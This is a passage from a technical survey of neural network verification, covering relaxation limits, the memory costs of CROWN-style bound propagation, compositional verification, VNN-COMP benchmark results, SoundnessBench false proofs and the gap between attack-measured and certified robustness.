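For networks in general, however, Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that no convex relaxation of this kind is always exact, even if it relaxes each whole layer as tightly as possible. In their example, the first layer maps a square of inputs to a triangle with a spike along each axis, ending at (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex region that contains both tips also contains their midpoint (1, 1), which no input produces. The later layers map each point (u1, u2) to |u1 - 1| + |u2 - 1|, which is at least 1 everywhere on the true shape but 0 at the midpoint, so the relaxation cannot even prove that the output is positive.

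The error can be arbitrarily large, and an error remains possible even if the relaxation spans any fixed fraction of the layers short of all of them. The theorem concerns specially constructed networks, so it does not establish how large the error is in trained ones. It does mean that a complete verifier needs something besides relaxation, such as branch and bound. The tighter bounds can help branch and bound because, in the worst case, it has to check no more cases than with single-neuron relaxations, and sometimes exponentially fewer.

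Joint constraints take a lot of computation. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute them for only a few neurons, which they choose with the rules that verifiers normally use to pick neurons for splitting. Their version of the verifier Marabou solved 49 percent more problems than the original and took 17 percent less time. The networks were fully connected digit classifiers, far smaller than the image classifiers in current competitions.

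*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) achieved a much larger gain on a different kind of input set, a ball of inputs within a fixed Euclidean distance of the original. Standard bound propagation encloses this ball in a box when it relaxes the ReLUs. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times as far for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. *SDP-CROWN* derives linear bounds from the ball itself, using one extra parameter per layer.

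On an image classifier with 2.47 million parameters, the method certified 63.5 percent of images, against 2.5 percent for α-CROWN and 6.0 percent for the cutting-plane method of Zhou and colleagues. Simply multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants certified 47.5 percent, so much of the earlier methods' failure came from a poor match between the bounds and the input set. That product would certify far less on a network whose layers had large constants.

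### Why the curves do not carry over

The estimate of 10⁻⁵³ applies to IBP on random weights, and training can change tightness by many orders of magnitude. The four-layer CIFAR-10 networks, which shared an architecture, had a tightness of 0.001 after adversarial training and 0.803 after IBP training. If each hidden layer contributed an equal factor, that factor would be 0.1 with adversarial training and 0.93 with IBP training. Over the 31 hidden layers of a 32-layer network, tightness would then be 10⁻³¹ with adversarial training and about 0.1 with IBP training.

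Neither number is a forecast. In the depth experiment, the tightness of IBP-trained networks stopped falling at seven layers, whereas a constant factor below 1 per layer would make it keep falling. Training also affects linear methods. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, the best triangle method fell 27 points short of the exact solver on the adversarially trained network, but less than three points short on the network trained with the fast method's bounds.

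A curve measured on random or ordinary networks therefore overstates how loose the bounds will be on a network trained for tight bounds. Conversely, good bounds on a specially trained classifier are little evidence of how tight the bounds will be on a network of the same size trained only to perform well, such as a typical language model.

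## Experiments on memory use

Tighter bounds take more memory as well as more time. IBP needs only two numbers per neuron, while CROWN and α-CROWN hold large tables of coefficients and slopes. A data-centre GPU has a fixed amount of memory, usually tens of gigabytes, and a verifier that exceeds it normally stops with an error instead of running more slowly. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured what fills the memory and how much a second GPU helps. They used two 48 GB GPUs and adapted two methods for training models too large for one chip.

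### Splitting the computation

The first method, tensor parallelism, gives each GPU half of every weight matrix and half of the multiplications. Each GPU then holds only half of the coefficients that CROWN carries backwards through the network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested this on their network, whose first layer has 1.07 billion weights (about 4 GB), using CROWN to compute bounds around each of 2,048 inputs at once. Peak memory fell from 26,826 MB on one GPU to 13,513 MB on each of two. The reduction was slightly less than half because both GPUs keep a full copy of the inputs and some buffers for communication.

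Even in this very wide network, the weights made up only about 15 percent of the original peak memory use. An array with one number per hidden neuron for each of the 2,048 inputs takes about 2 GB, so the rest of the memory could hold about eleven such arrays.

The split also changed the bounds. The program divides a network into zones of two layers each. With one zone, the bounds differed from the single-GPU result by about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is rounding error. With two zones the difference was 2.5 to 5.6, and with three it was about 790. To bound a ReLU inside a zone with CROWN, the GPUs would have to exchange data at every step, so the program uses IBP there. The bounds remained sound, but a difference of 790 would leave almost any property of a digit classifier undecided.

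### Splitting only the stored weights

The second method, fully sharded data parallelism, divides the storage but not the computation. Each GPU stores half of every weight matrix. Just before a layer's calculation, the GPUs exchange halves so that each has the full matrix, and afterwards they delete the half they received. Each GPU does the same arithmetic as a single GPU would, and in all eight tests the bounds were identical to the last bit.

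| Layers | Width | Peak on one GPU | Peak on each of two GPUs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,096 | 3,800 MB | 2,527 MB | 34% |
| 4 | 8,192 | 14,759 MB | 9,782 MB | 34% |
| 8 | 4,096 | 16,726 MB | 10,232 MB | 39% |

At widths of 1,024 or less, the savings were negligible.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin also give a simple model of CROWN's memory use. In a network with d layers of width h, each weight matrix has h² entries. CROWN also holds C coefficient matrices of the same size at any one time, where C depends on how the program schedules its work. With P GPUs, the number of values on each is roughly:

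- (d + C)h² on a single GPU;
- (d + C)h²/P if the GPUs split the computation;
- (d/P + 1 + C)h² if they split only the stored weights.

In the last formula, d/P is each GPU's share of the weights, 1 is the full matrix for the current layer, and C is the coefficient matrices, which every GPU holds in full. Adding GPUs reduces only the first term, so each GPU always needs memory for at least (1 + C)h² values.

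For four layers, two GPUs and a C between 1 and 4, the model predicts a saving of about 12 to 20 percent, well below the measured 34 percent. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the difference to extra buffers that auto_LiRPA, the library underlying the verifier, creates on a single GPU and partly avoids in the split version. The sizes support this explanation, since the split saved 1.3 GB but four weight matrices of width 4,096 take up less than 0.3 GB in total. Most of the saving therefore came from something other than dividing the weights, and a single-GPU program with smaller buffers might achieve much of it too.

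### Tuned slopes take up the most memory

These savings disappeared when Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran the complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, with branch and bound. In an early comparison that seemed to show a 27-fold advantage for two GPUs, the single-GPU version had enlarged its batches automatically, so the two versions were doing different work. The researchers then made both versions process the same number of cases.

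The test network was a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons, whose weights take up about 1.5 MB. With batches of 4,096 cases, the search needed 1,537 MB, about a thousand times as much. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute nearly all of this to the tuned slopes, because each case has its own set. Dividing the weights between two GPUs saved no measurable memory and added about 4 MB for communication.

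Memory depended heavily on the batch size. With 512 cases, the peak was only 212 MB. The two measurements imply about 0.37 MB per additional case, or roughly 60 stored numbers per neuron. A verifier can therefore save memory by processing fewer cases at once, although it then uses less of the GPU's parallelism.

α,β-CROWN proved a property of a large image classifier without any splitting, so a smaller batch would not have reduced memory use. The classifier is a ResNet, a network with connections that skip over layers. Its weights take up about 95 MB, but the slopes for a single tuned set of bounds needed more than 4 GB.

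### One slope for every pair of neurons

The slopes take up so much memory because α-CROWN can use a different slope for the same neuron each time it bounds a later one. The slope that gives the best bound on one later neuron may be a poor choice for another. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) points out that bounding every hidden neuron this way requires two full sets of slopes per neuron, one for its lower bound and one for its upper bound.

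The network in the earlier timing example has 32 layers of 4,096 neurons, or N = 131,072 neurons in total. Suppose that every neuron is unstable, the network processes one token, and the verifier stores one 32-bit slope for each pair of a bounded neuron and an earlier neuron. There are about N²/2, or 8.6 billion, such pairs, so the slopes take up about 34 GB, or 16 times as much as the weights. This ratio is half the number of layers, so it increases with depth but not with width.

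Actual memory use would be higher. Separate slopes for lower and upper limits double the total to 69 GB. auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* lists Adam as the default tuning method. Adam keeps two running averages for each slope, in addition to the slope itself and its gradient. Storing these four numbers per slope brings the total to about 275 GB.

With 1,000 tokens, either neuron in a pair can belong to any token, so there are a million times as many pairs. The basic estimate of 34 GB becomes 34 petabytes, which would fill about 430,000 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. A left-to-right model needs about half as much. By the earlier estimate, a thousand accelerators could compute one untuned set of bounds for this network in under half an hour. With 80 GB of memory each, they could store only about 0.2 percent of the slopes. For fully tuned bounds on long inputs, memory is therefore a more serious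 obstacle than computing time.

### Ways to store fewer slopes

Verifiers have several ways to avoid storing one slope per pair. The table shows the memory that three of them need for the same network, again assuming one 32-bit number per slope. N is now the number of neurons across all tokens, and m is the number of layers.

| Version | Slopes | Memory for 1 token | Memory for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
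| One slope per pair | N²/2 | 34 GB | 34 PB |
| The same, with 10% of neurons unstable | N²/200 | 0.34 GB | 340 TB |
| Slopes shared by all bounded neurons in a layer | mN/2 | 8 MB | 8 GB |
| Slopes for one output margin only | N | 0.5 MB | 0.5 GB |

Storing slopes only for unstable neurons does not loosen the bounds, because a stable ReLU is already linear. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes Luna, a new C++ version of α-CROWN that uses this approach. Luna first runs IBP to find the stable neurons. In a deep network without special training, however, IBP's intervals may be so wide that almost every neuron appears unstable, and the approach would then save little memory.

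Sharing slopes saves much more memory. The verifier still tunes a slope for each earlier neuron, but uses that slope for every neuron it bounds in the same later layer. Ferrari and colleagues do this in their verifier, and the documentation for auto_LiRPA suggests it for very large models "at a cost of slightly looser bound". The bounds are looser because one slope has to suit thousands of neurons. Neither source measures how much looser they become as the layer gets wider.

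The last version in the table, auto_LiRPA's default, tunes only the bound on the output. The verifier bounds the hidden neurons once, with untuned slopes, and keeps those bounds fixed. Xu and colleagues explain that tuning can then do no better than the triangle relaxation built from those fixed bounds. If the verifier tunes the hidden bounds too, the triangles shrink. In their example, joint tuning soon gave a tighter bound than solving the original triangle relaxation exactly. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, α,β-CROWN still tunes hidden and final bounds jointly.

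Experiments with Luna, which tunes the hidden bounds, give a rough idea of the size of this loss. LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA in its default configuration on 11 sets of competition problems. With 20 tuning steps on a GPU, Luna's average bounds were 10 percent narrower on one set. On the others they were at most about 3 percent narrower, and often the same. The two programs also differ in other ways, so not all of the difference comes from the hidden bounds. The loss could be greater in deeper networks.

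A verifier could also tune the slopes for one hidden neuron at a time, record the resulting bound and discard the slopes. This would keep memory use low while still tightening each hidden bound, but the verifier could no longer adjust all the bounds together to improve the final result.

Another option is to set each slope by a fixed rule instead of tuning it, as the verifier of Müller and colleagues does. This verifier also skips the zero coefficients, which saves memory as well as time. It reached about a million neurons, while earlier GPU programs for the same kind of bounds ran out of memory at about 170,000.

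### Verifying a network in pieces

Another approach is to divide the network into consecutive pieces and verify them one after another, so that only one piece has to fit in memory. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a program that does this by passing each piece to an existing verifier, such as α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. CoVeNN proves that each output of one piece stays within an interval, then uses those intervals as the input set for the next piece. If every step succeeds, CoVeNN has proved the property for the whole network.

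The first intervals are often too wide, so CoVeNN tries to narrow them. In an example from Duong and colleagues, CoVeNN cuts a network at a point where it has two values. The verifier's first intervals for these values, [-5, 5] and [-10, 10], are too wide to prove the property. A search over sample inputs reaches only [-2, 2] and [-4, 4], but other inputs might produce values outside these ranges. CoVeNN therefore proposes intervals in between, [-3, 3] and [-5, 5]. The verifier cannot prove these, but the bounds it computes while trying show that the values stay within [-4, 4] and [-7, 7]. These intervals are narrow enough to prove the property on the second piece.

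The team tested CoVeNN on seven networks with 20 specifications each, using a GPU with 24 GB of memory and a limit of one hour per problem. Four were ResNets with robustness specifications. The other three were autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it. Their specifications require the reconstruction to stay close to the original image when the input changes slightly. The table shows how many specifications each method proved with NeuralSAT as the underlying verifier.

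| Networks | Parameters | Properties | NeuralSAT alone | In pieces, without narrowing | In pieces, with narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three autoencoders | 10,000–39,000 | 60 | 3 | 3 | 44 |
| Smallest ResNet | 113,000 | 20 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Three larger ResNets | 230,000–706,000 | 60 | 0 | 31 | 40 |
| Total | | 140 | 14 | 45 | 95 |

CoVeNN proved nearly seven times as many properties as NeuralSAT alone. With α,β-CROWN as the underlying verifier, it proved 59 properties, compared with 11 for α,β-CROWN alone. The largest ResNet has 110 layers and about a million neurons, and CoVeNN proved 13 of its 20 properties by dividing it into three pieces. Running the original verifiers on CPUs instead was impractical. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* reports that, on problems that had exceeded the GPU's memory, they either ran out of memory again or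 took more than 30 minutes to compute a single set of bounds.

The sevenfold increase depends on the choice of networks, because Duong and colleagues deliberately looked for problems that existing verifiers could not handle. On the smallest ResNet, which fits entirely in memory, CoVeNN had no advantage. Even the largest network has fewer than a million parameters, so these results extend verification to much deeper networks than before, but not to networks with many parameters.

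Passing only intervals between pieces also has the same drawback as IBP, but only at the cuts. In the earlier example with y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 - x2, a cut after y1 and y2 would make the computed range of y1 + y2 twice as wide as the true range. Narrowing cannot fix this, because the intervals for y1 and y2 are already exact. CoVeNN limits the loss of precision by preferring cuts that few values cross. Autoencoders have a natural place for such a cut, where they compress the image most. A typical language model does not, because each layer passes on thousands of values for every token.

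Splitting the network into more pieces saves memory but makes the bounds looser. If the 32-layer network were split into eight equal pieces, each would have an eighth of the neurons and so about 1/64 of the pairs, which would reduce the basic slope estimate from 34 GB to about 0.5 GB. With 32 pieces of one layer each, there would be no slopes to store, but the method would be the same as IBP.

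## What competition results show about solvable network size

The main comparison of which proofs verifiers can finish is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. Verifiers run on shared problems, which involve networks with from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The results are observational, because nobody varies network size while holding everything else constant, and the entrants help choose the problems.

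### Limits on time and hardware

Whoever proposes a benchmark, which is a set of problems, also sets a time limit for each problem. The limits can total at most six hours, so a benchmark with 200 problems allows less than two minutes for each on average. The 18 problems for VGG-16 can have 20 minutes each. A tool earns ten points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for an undecided problem, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

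Each team chooses one of three rented machines. Two have a single GPU, with 16 or 24 GB of memory, and the third has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU. The hardware alone limits network size. Six billion parameters stored as 32-bit numbers would fill the larger GPU's memory, leaving no room for coefficients or slopes. VGG-16's weights need only about 0.55 GB.

Some evidence suggests that modestly extending a 100-second time limit would let a verifier solve few more problems. Of the last 23 problems that Kaulen and colleagues list for TinyImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, α,β-CROWN solved 18 within 39 seconds and none of the other five within 100. One would expect this if the number of cases to check grows exponentially with a problem's difficulty, since most searches would then end either early or long after the limit.

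### Parameter count and the share of problems solved

The table shows 2025 competition results for two tools. α,β-CROWN, the winner, ran on the 24 GB GPU. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, came third using only CPU cores. "Varying inputs" is the effective input dimension, and the proofs and refutations are α,β-CROWN's.

| Networks | Parameters | Varying inputs | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
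|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 100% | 78% |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 9 | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 15 | 17 | 100% | 100% |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 194 | 0 | 100% | 21% |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 64.5% | 43% |
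| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 137 | 38 | 87.5% | 51.5% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% | 41.5% |
| Encoded logic puzzles | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 59% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% | 99.5% |

Parameter count did not determine how hard a benchmark was. α,β-CROWN solved every problem in the four benchmarks with the largest networks. It solved the smallest share of problems for the vision transformers, which have about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGG-16. PyRAT solved every problem for the image generators but only 59 percent of those for the logic puzzles, whose networks have at most 35,000 parameters.

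The number of varying inputs is a better guide than network size to what a verifier can solve. α,β-CROWN solved every instance in the benchmarks with at most 308 varying inputs. Among the networks in the table with thousands of possible varying inputs, it solved every instance only for VGG-16. When few inputs vary, a verifier can cover them by splitting their ranges. Cutting five ranges into ten pieces each gives 100,000 boxes, which a GPU can bound in a few batches, but merely halving 3,072 ranges gives about 10⁹²⁴ boxes, which is too many to check.

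The image generators, for example, each produce a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network then estimates the distance from the image. The specification requires the estimate to stay close to the requested distance. The images contain thousands of values, but they all depend on five inputs, which are the requested distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. Each of these five can vary only within a small range.

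The lattice networks are also simpler than their size suggests. Each selects among a set of linear functions of two inputs. Their designer converted them into fully connected networks to make them compatible with more tools, which added many zero weights.

A problem with a small input dimension can still be hard. The logic puzzles are formulas with 2 to 100 true-or-false variables, encoded as networks with one hidden layer. Proving that a formula has no solution means ruling out every combination of values. PyRAT found all 50 possible counterexamples but only 9 of the 50 possible proofs.

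### Proofs and counterexamples

The share of problems solved includes both proofs, which must cover the whole input set, and counterexamples, which need only one bad input. In one aerospace benchmark, up to 1.2 million inputs could vary, and both α,β-CROWN and PyRAT solved all six problems by finding counterexamples. On a set of traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN solved 43 of 45 problems, all by finding counterexamples. Neither result is evidence that verifiers can prove properties when so many inputs vary.

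The same distinction matters for the largest lattice networks. The running times fall into eight groups of four, which match the benchmark's eight network sizes. α,β-CROWN refuted all four properties in the slowest group, which presumably contains the 67-million-parameter networks. In the next-slowest group it proved one property, in 12 seconds. Judging by the range of parameter counts, network size grows roughly as the fourth power of the size setting, so the network in that proof would have about 39 million parameters.

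More importantly, the VGG-16 total also combines single-pixel and whole-image specifications. A single-pixel specification varies at most three inputs, fewer than ACAS Xu, while a whole-image specification varies 150,528. Kaulen and colleagues do not break down the 18 results by the number of pixels varied. Since α,β-CROWN solved all 18, it must have solved at least one whole-image problem, but that could be the one it refuted.

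The benchmark's description also gives no perturbation radius. A small enough radius leaves almost every ReLU stable, even in a very large network. The results therefore show that verifiers can prove some properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but not that they can prove robustness to whole-image changes at a useful radius. PyRAT proved 13 of the 18 properties and nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University, proved 14, both without a GPU, which gives the proofs some independent support.

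### Comparisons between similar networks

Benchmarks differ in images, radii and training, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of network size. A benchmark introduced in 2026 allows a closer comparison. Its designer trained a standard and a wider version of a seven-layer classifier to be certifiably robust, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test properties per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The table shows the results from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

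| Dataset and radius | Version | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

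At the smaller radius on CIFAR-10, the wider network had higher ordinary accuracy but lower certified accuracy, and α,β-CROWN ran out of time more than twice as often on it as on the standard network. If all the undecided properties were true, certified accuracy would be 74.6 percent for the wide network and 72.6 percent for the standard one. The wide network may therefore be more robust, with the time limit hiding the difference. At 8/255, width did not affect the share of timeouts. One likely reason is that training for a larger radius produces networks with tighter bounds.

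Another benchmark includes networks rewritten by a program called Relusplitter, which makes stable neurons unstable without changing the network's output for any input. In 2025, the benchmark mixed original and rewritten networks, including some from ACAS Xu, and none had more than 625,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved 78 percent of the problems and nnenum solved 11 percent, although both had solved every problem in the ordinary ACAS Xu benchmark. Some of the original networks came from harder benchmarks than ACAS Xu, so the rewriting does not account for the whole drop.

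### How entrants and proposers influence the results

The competition's problems are not a random sample of networks and specifications. In 2025, VNN-COMP gave each tool team one vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks supported by at least half the teams formed the regular track, which determined the overall ranking, and the rest formed an extended track. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems (95 percent) in the regular track and 606 of 749 (81 percent) in the extended track. This is consistent with teams preferring problems their tools could handle, though they may also have voted against networks with operations their tools did not support. VGG-16 and the vision transformers were in the extended track that year and moved to the regular track in 2026.

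One benchmark accounts for 40 percent of the 2025 regular track. Its 1,080 problems involve classifying sentences, for example to detect whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network then classifies a 30-number version of that list. α,β-CROWN solved all of the problems, but they cover only the small network, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model.

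Teams also have time to adapt their tools to the chosen benchmarks. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) schedules the benchmark vote for May 29 and sets a June 30 deadline for final tool scripts. The organizers release the final test problems only after teams have chosen their settings, which makes it harder to tune a tool to individual problems but not to a type of network.

Many of those who propose benchmarks also compete. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 25 benchmarks in 2025, including the ResNets and vision transformers in the table. The team cut the transformers down to two or three layers with three attention heads each. It also replaced layer normalization, which rescales values differently for each input, with batch normalization, a fixed linear step after training. The resulting networks classify only about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images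 correctly. For an object-detection benchmark, the team replaced the main part of the detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller network.

The team then filtered the transformer problems, which all use a radius of 1/255. It removed every image for which an attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, and every image that a method similar to CROWN could easily prove robust. α,β-CROWN could probably have solved most problems of both kinds, so it would probably solve a larger share of unfiltered images than the 62.5 percent it solved here.

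A different filter for the CIFAR-100 ResNets removed images that plain CROWN could prove robust but kept some with known counterexamples, which made up about 18 percent of the benchmark. So although α,β-CROWN solved similar shares of the two benchmarks, 64.5 and 62.5 percent, the networks may not be about equally hard to verify.

### SoundnessBench and false proofs

A false proof can easily go unnoticed, because the organizers usually do not know the correct answer and can reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. False proofs are especially hard to catch on the filtered transformer benchmark, because the team removed almost every problem for which an attack could find a counterexample.

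The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench to detect when verifiers claim false proofs. It includes specifications with counterexamples that are hard for standard attacks to find. All 50 problems in the 2025 edition had a counterexample, so any claimed proof was false. These problems used a network with 1.7 million parameters and about 12,000 varying inputs.

| Tool | Counterexamples found | False proofs | Undecided |
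|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 8 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 32 |

Two of the three tools reported false proofs. CORA is a verifier from the Technical University of Munich. α,β-CROWN had a perfect result, but its own team designed the benchmark, so this is weaker evidence of soundness than the same result on an independent group's benchmark would be.

The official scoring initially counted the false proofs as correct because it accepted a counterexample only if the network's output broke the specification with zero tolerance when the organizers reran it. Rounding can change that output slightly from one machine to another. Kaulen and colleagues also calculated scores with a tolerance of one millionth, which lowered NeuralSAT's score on SoundnessBench from 420 points to -1,500 and CORA's from 180 to -2,700.

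The tolerance also changed the ranking on the CIFAR-100 ResNets. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, had come first by claiming proofs for 190 of 200 problems, compared with 100 for α,β-CROWN. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's results counted as wrong and it came last. NNV includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain why it claimed so many proofs. Its 190 claimed proofs should not count as a record for sound verification.

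For 2026, the organizers fixed the software they use to check counterexamples. A counterexample now counts against another tool's claimed proof only if it violates the specification exactly, though one that misses by up to 10⁻⁴ in the output still earns points. The organizers also expanded SoundnessBench to 60 problems and added a residual network.

### What a record of the largest network can show

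VGG-16 entered the competition in 2022 and was still the largest network with a listed parameter count in 2026, when the competition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The largest listed parameter count therefore did not grow between those two editions, even though verifiers have improved in other ways.

Verifiers have improved on the ACAS Xu networks, which have stayed the same size. Early verification runs on these problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. One of them, nnenum, did so without a GPU.

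Progress also depends on how much work goes into the tools. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, against 12 other tools. Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months using the AI coding agent Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool, came ninth. It runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the problem, without ever splitting it into cases.

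The largest network solved in a competition shows that the tools and hardware of the time could decide some property of a network that size. It doesn't set an upper limit, because the competition includes only networks that someone has proposed and that fit on its machines. It also doesn't show how verification time grows with size, since successive record holders may differ in their varying inputs, radius and training. Someone could break the record without improving any verifier by proposing a larger image generator with five varying inputs and narrow enough ranges.

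## The gap between attack-measured and certified robustness

The number of inputs that neither a verifier nor an attack can settle on the same network is a more informative measure than the size of the largest network solved.

### The undecided share

Take one network, one set of test images and one perturbation radius. Let V be the certified accuracy and A the attack-measured accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried. If the verifier is sound, every proved image is robust, and no successfully attacked image is. The true robust accuracy, T, therefore satisfies

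V ≤ T ≤ A,

and A - V is the share of images left undecided.

The CIFAR-100 ResNets from the competition, which sort small images into 100 classes, give a real example with 200 problems. Zhou and colleagues proved 125 of them and put the upper limit at 168, because attacks broke 32 of the 200. V is 62.5 percent and A is 84 percent. The remaining 43 problems, or 21.5 percent, are undecided.

Some of these 43 properties may be true, in which case the verifier was too weak to prove them. Others may have counterexamples that the attack missed. A complete verifier with unlimited time would prove or refute each one. If it proved 30 and refuted 13, T would be 155 out of 200, or 77.5 percent, so 15 points of the gap would be due to the verifier and 6.5 to the attack. A complete verifier with a time limit resolves some of the properties, and each new proof raises V while each new counterexample lowers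 A.

On one small digit classifier, a version of Zhou and colleagues' verifier proved 76.5 percent of images robust, exactly the share that had survived the attack. The attack had therefore missed no counterexamples, and the gap left by earlier verifiers came entirely from their failure to prove that robust images were robust. On a set of 30 problems called oval22, the gap may instead come from counterexamples the attack missed. Zhou and colleagues give an upper limit of 27 provable problems, while *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), which presents a newer verifier, gives 29. If the problems were the same, the second attack missed at least two counterexamples. The newer verifier proved 27, so its paper shows a gap of two, but no problems would actually be left undecided.

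With only 200 images, a gap of 21.5 points is uncertain by about 6 points either way, although comparing two verifiers on the same images is more reliable. V and A must also come from the same images. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) attacked his networks on whole test sets but, for one comparison, ran the slow verifier on only the first 500 images. One TinyImageNet network scored 32.3 percent under attack and 32.6 percent certified, which would make the gap negative.

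### Four generations of verifiers on the same networks

Zhou and colleagues compared their method, BICCOS, with three others. PRIMA relaxes groups of neurons jointly and does not split cases. β-CROWN is the branch-and-bound method of Wang and colleagues. GCP-CROWN adds cuts from a general-purpose optimization solver, while BICCOS derives cuts from its own search. The table gives the undecided share, A - V, in percentage points. The radius is 0.3 for the MNIST digit classifier and 2/255 for the CIFAR-10 networks. Times are BICCOS's averages over the problems it proved.

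| Network | A | PRIMA | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 76.5% | 32.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 50.0% | 8.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 49.5% | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 53.0% | 15.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4 | 57.5% | 9.0 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 5.2 |
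| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 65.0% | 27.0 | 17.5 | 16.0 | 10.5 | 17.8 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | 63.5% | 10.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 8.3 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 78.5% | – | 11.0 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 16.3 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 84.0% | – | 24.5 | 24.5 | 21.5 | 13.6 |

The average gap across the seven small networks fell from 15.2 points with PRIMA to 7.9 with β-CROWN, 5.5 with GCP-CROWN and 3.0 with BICCOS. Most of the gap measured with PRIMA was therefore due to the weakness of the verifier.

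The ResNets in the last two rows are much larger. Zhou and colleagues report that networks from these benchmarks have 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, although the 2025 competition report lists only 2.5 to 3.8 million. From β-CROWN to BICCOS, the gap shrank by 62 percent on the small networks, but on the ResNets it shrank by only 23 percent for TinyImageNet and 12 percent for CIFAR-100. GCP-CROWN made no progress on the ResNets because its solver produced no cuts for networks of that size, so an improvement that works well on small networks may do nothing for larger ones.

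The average time per proof understates the difficulty because it excludes every problem that timed out. It can also rise as verifiers improve. On the MNIST network, it rose from 3.5 seconds with β-CROWN to 13.4 with BICCOS. The number of cases examined is more informative. The average of 63,810 cases mentioned earlier was for β-CROWN on the small CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Adv. β-CROWN's proofs averaged only 1,886 cases on the CIFAR-100 ResNets and 907 on TinyImageNet. Each case takes longer on a larger network, so a proof has to succeed with far fewer splits to finish within the time limit.

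### Cutting away what is already proved

*Clip-and-Verify* also shrinks the input box during the search. Suppose x1 and x2 each range over [-1, 1], and bound propagation shows that the margin is at least x1 + x2 + 1. This bound is negative at x1 = x2 = -1, so it does not prove the property for the whole box, but it does prove it wherever x1 + x2 > -1. In the unproved part, x1 + x2 ≤ -1, which is possible only if neither input exceeds 0. The verifier can therefore continue with the box [-1, 0] × [-1, 0], a quarter of the original area.

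Each split on a neuron also gives a linear condition on the inputs, which the method can use to shrink the box. It then updates the bounds on the hidden neurons without propagating them from scratch. For a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, *Clip-and-Verify* reports that this update takes 0.3 seconds per case, compared with up to 10 seconds for full propagation.

The next table gives the number of properties proved on residual networks. The last column is the number that survived attack.

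| Benchmark | Problems | β-CROWN | BICCOS | *Clip-and-Verify* with BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 72 | 60 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
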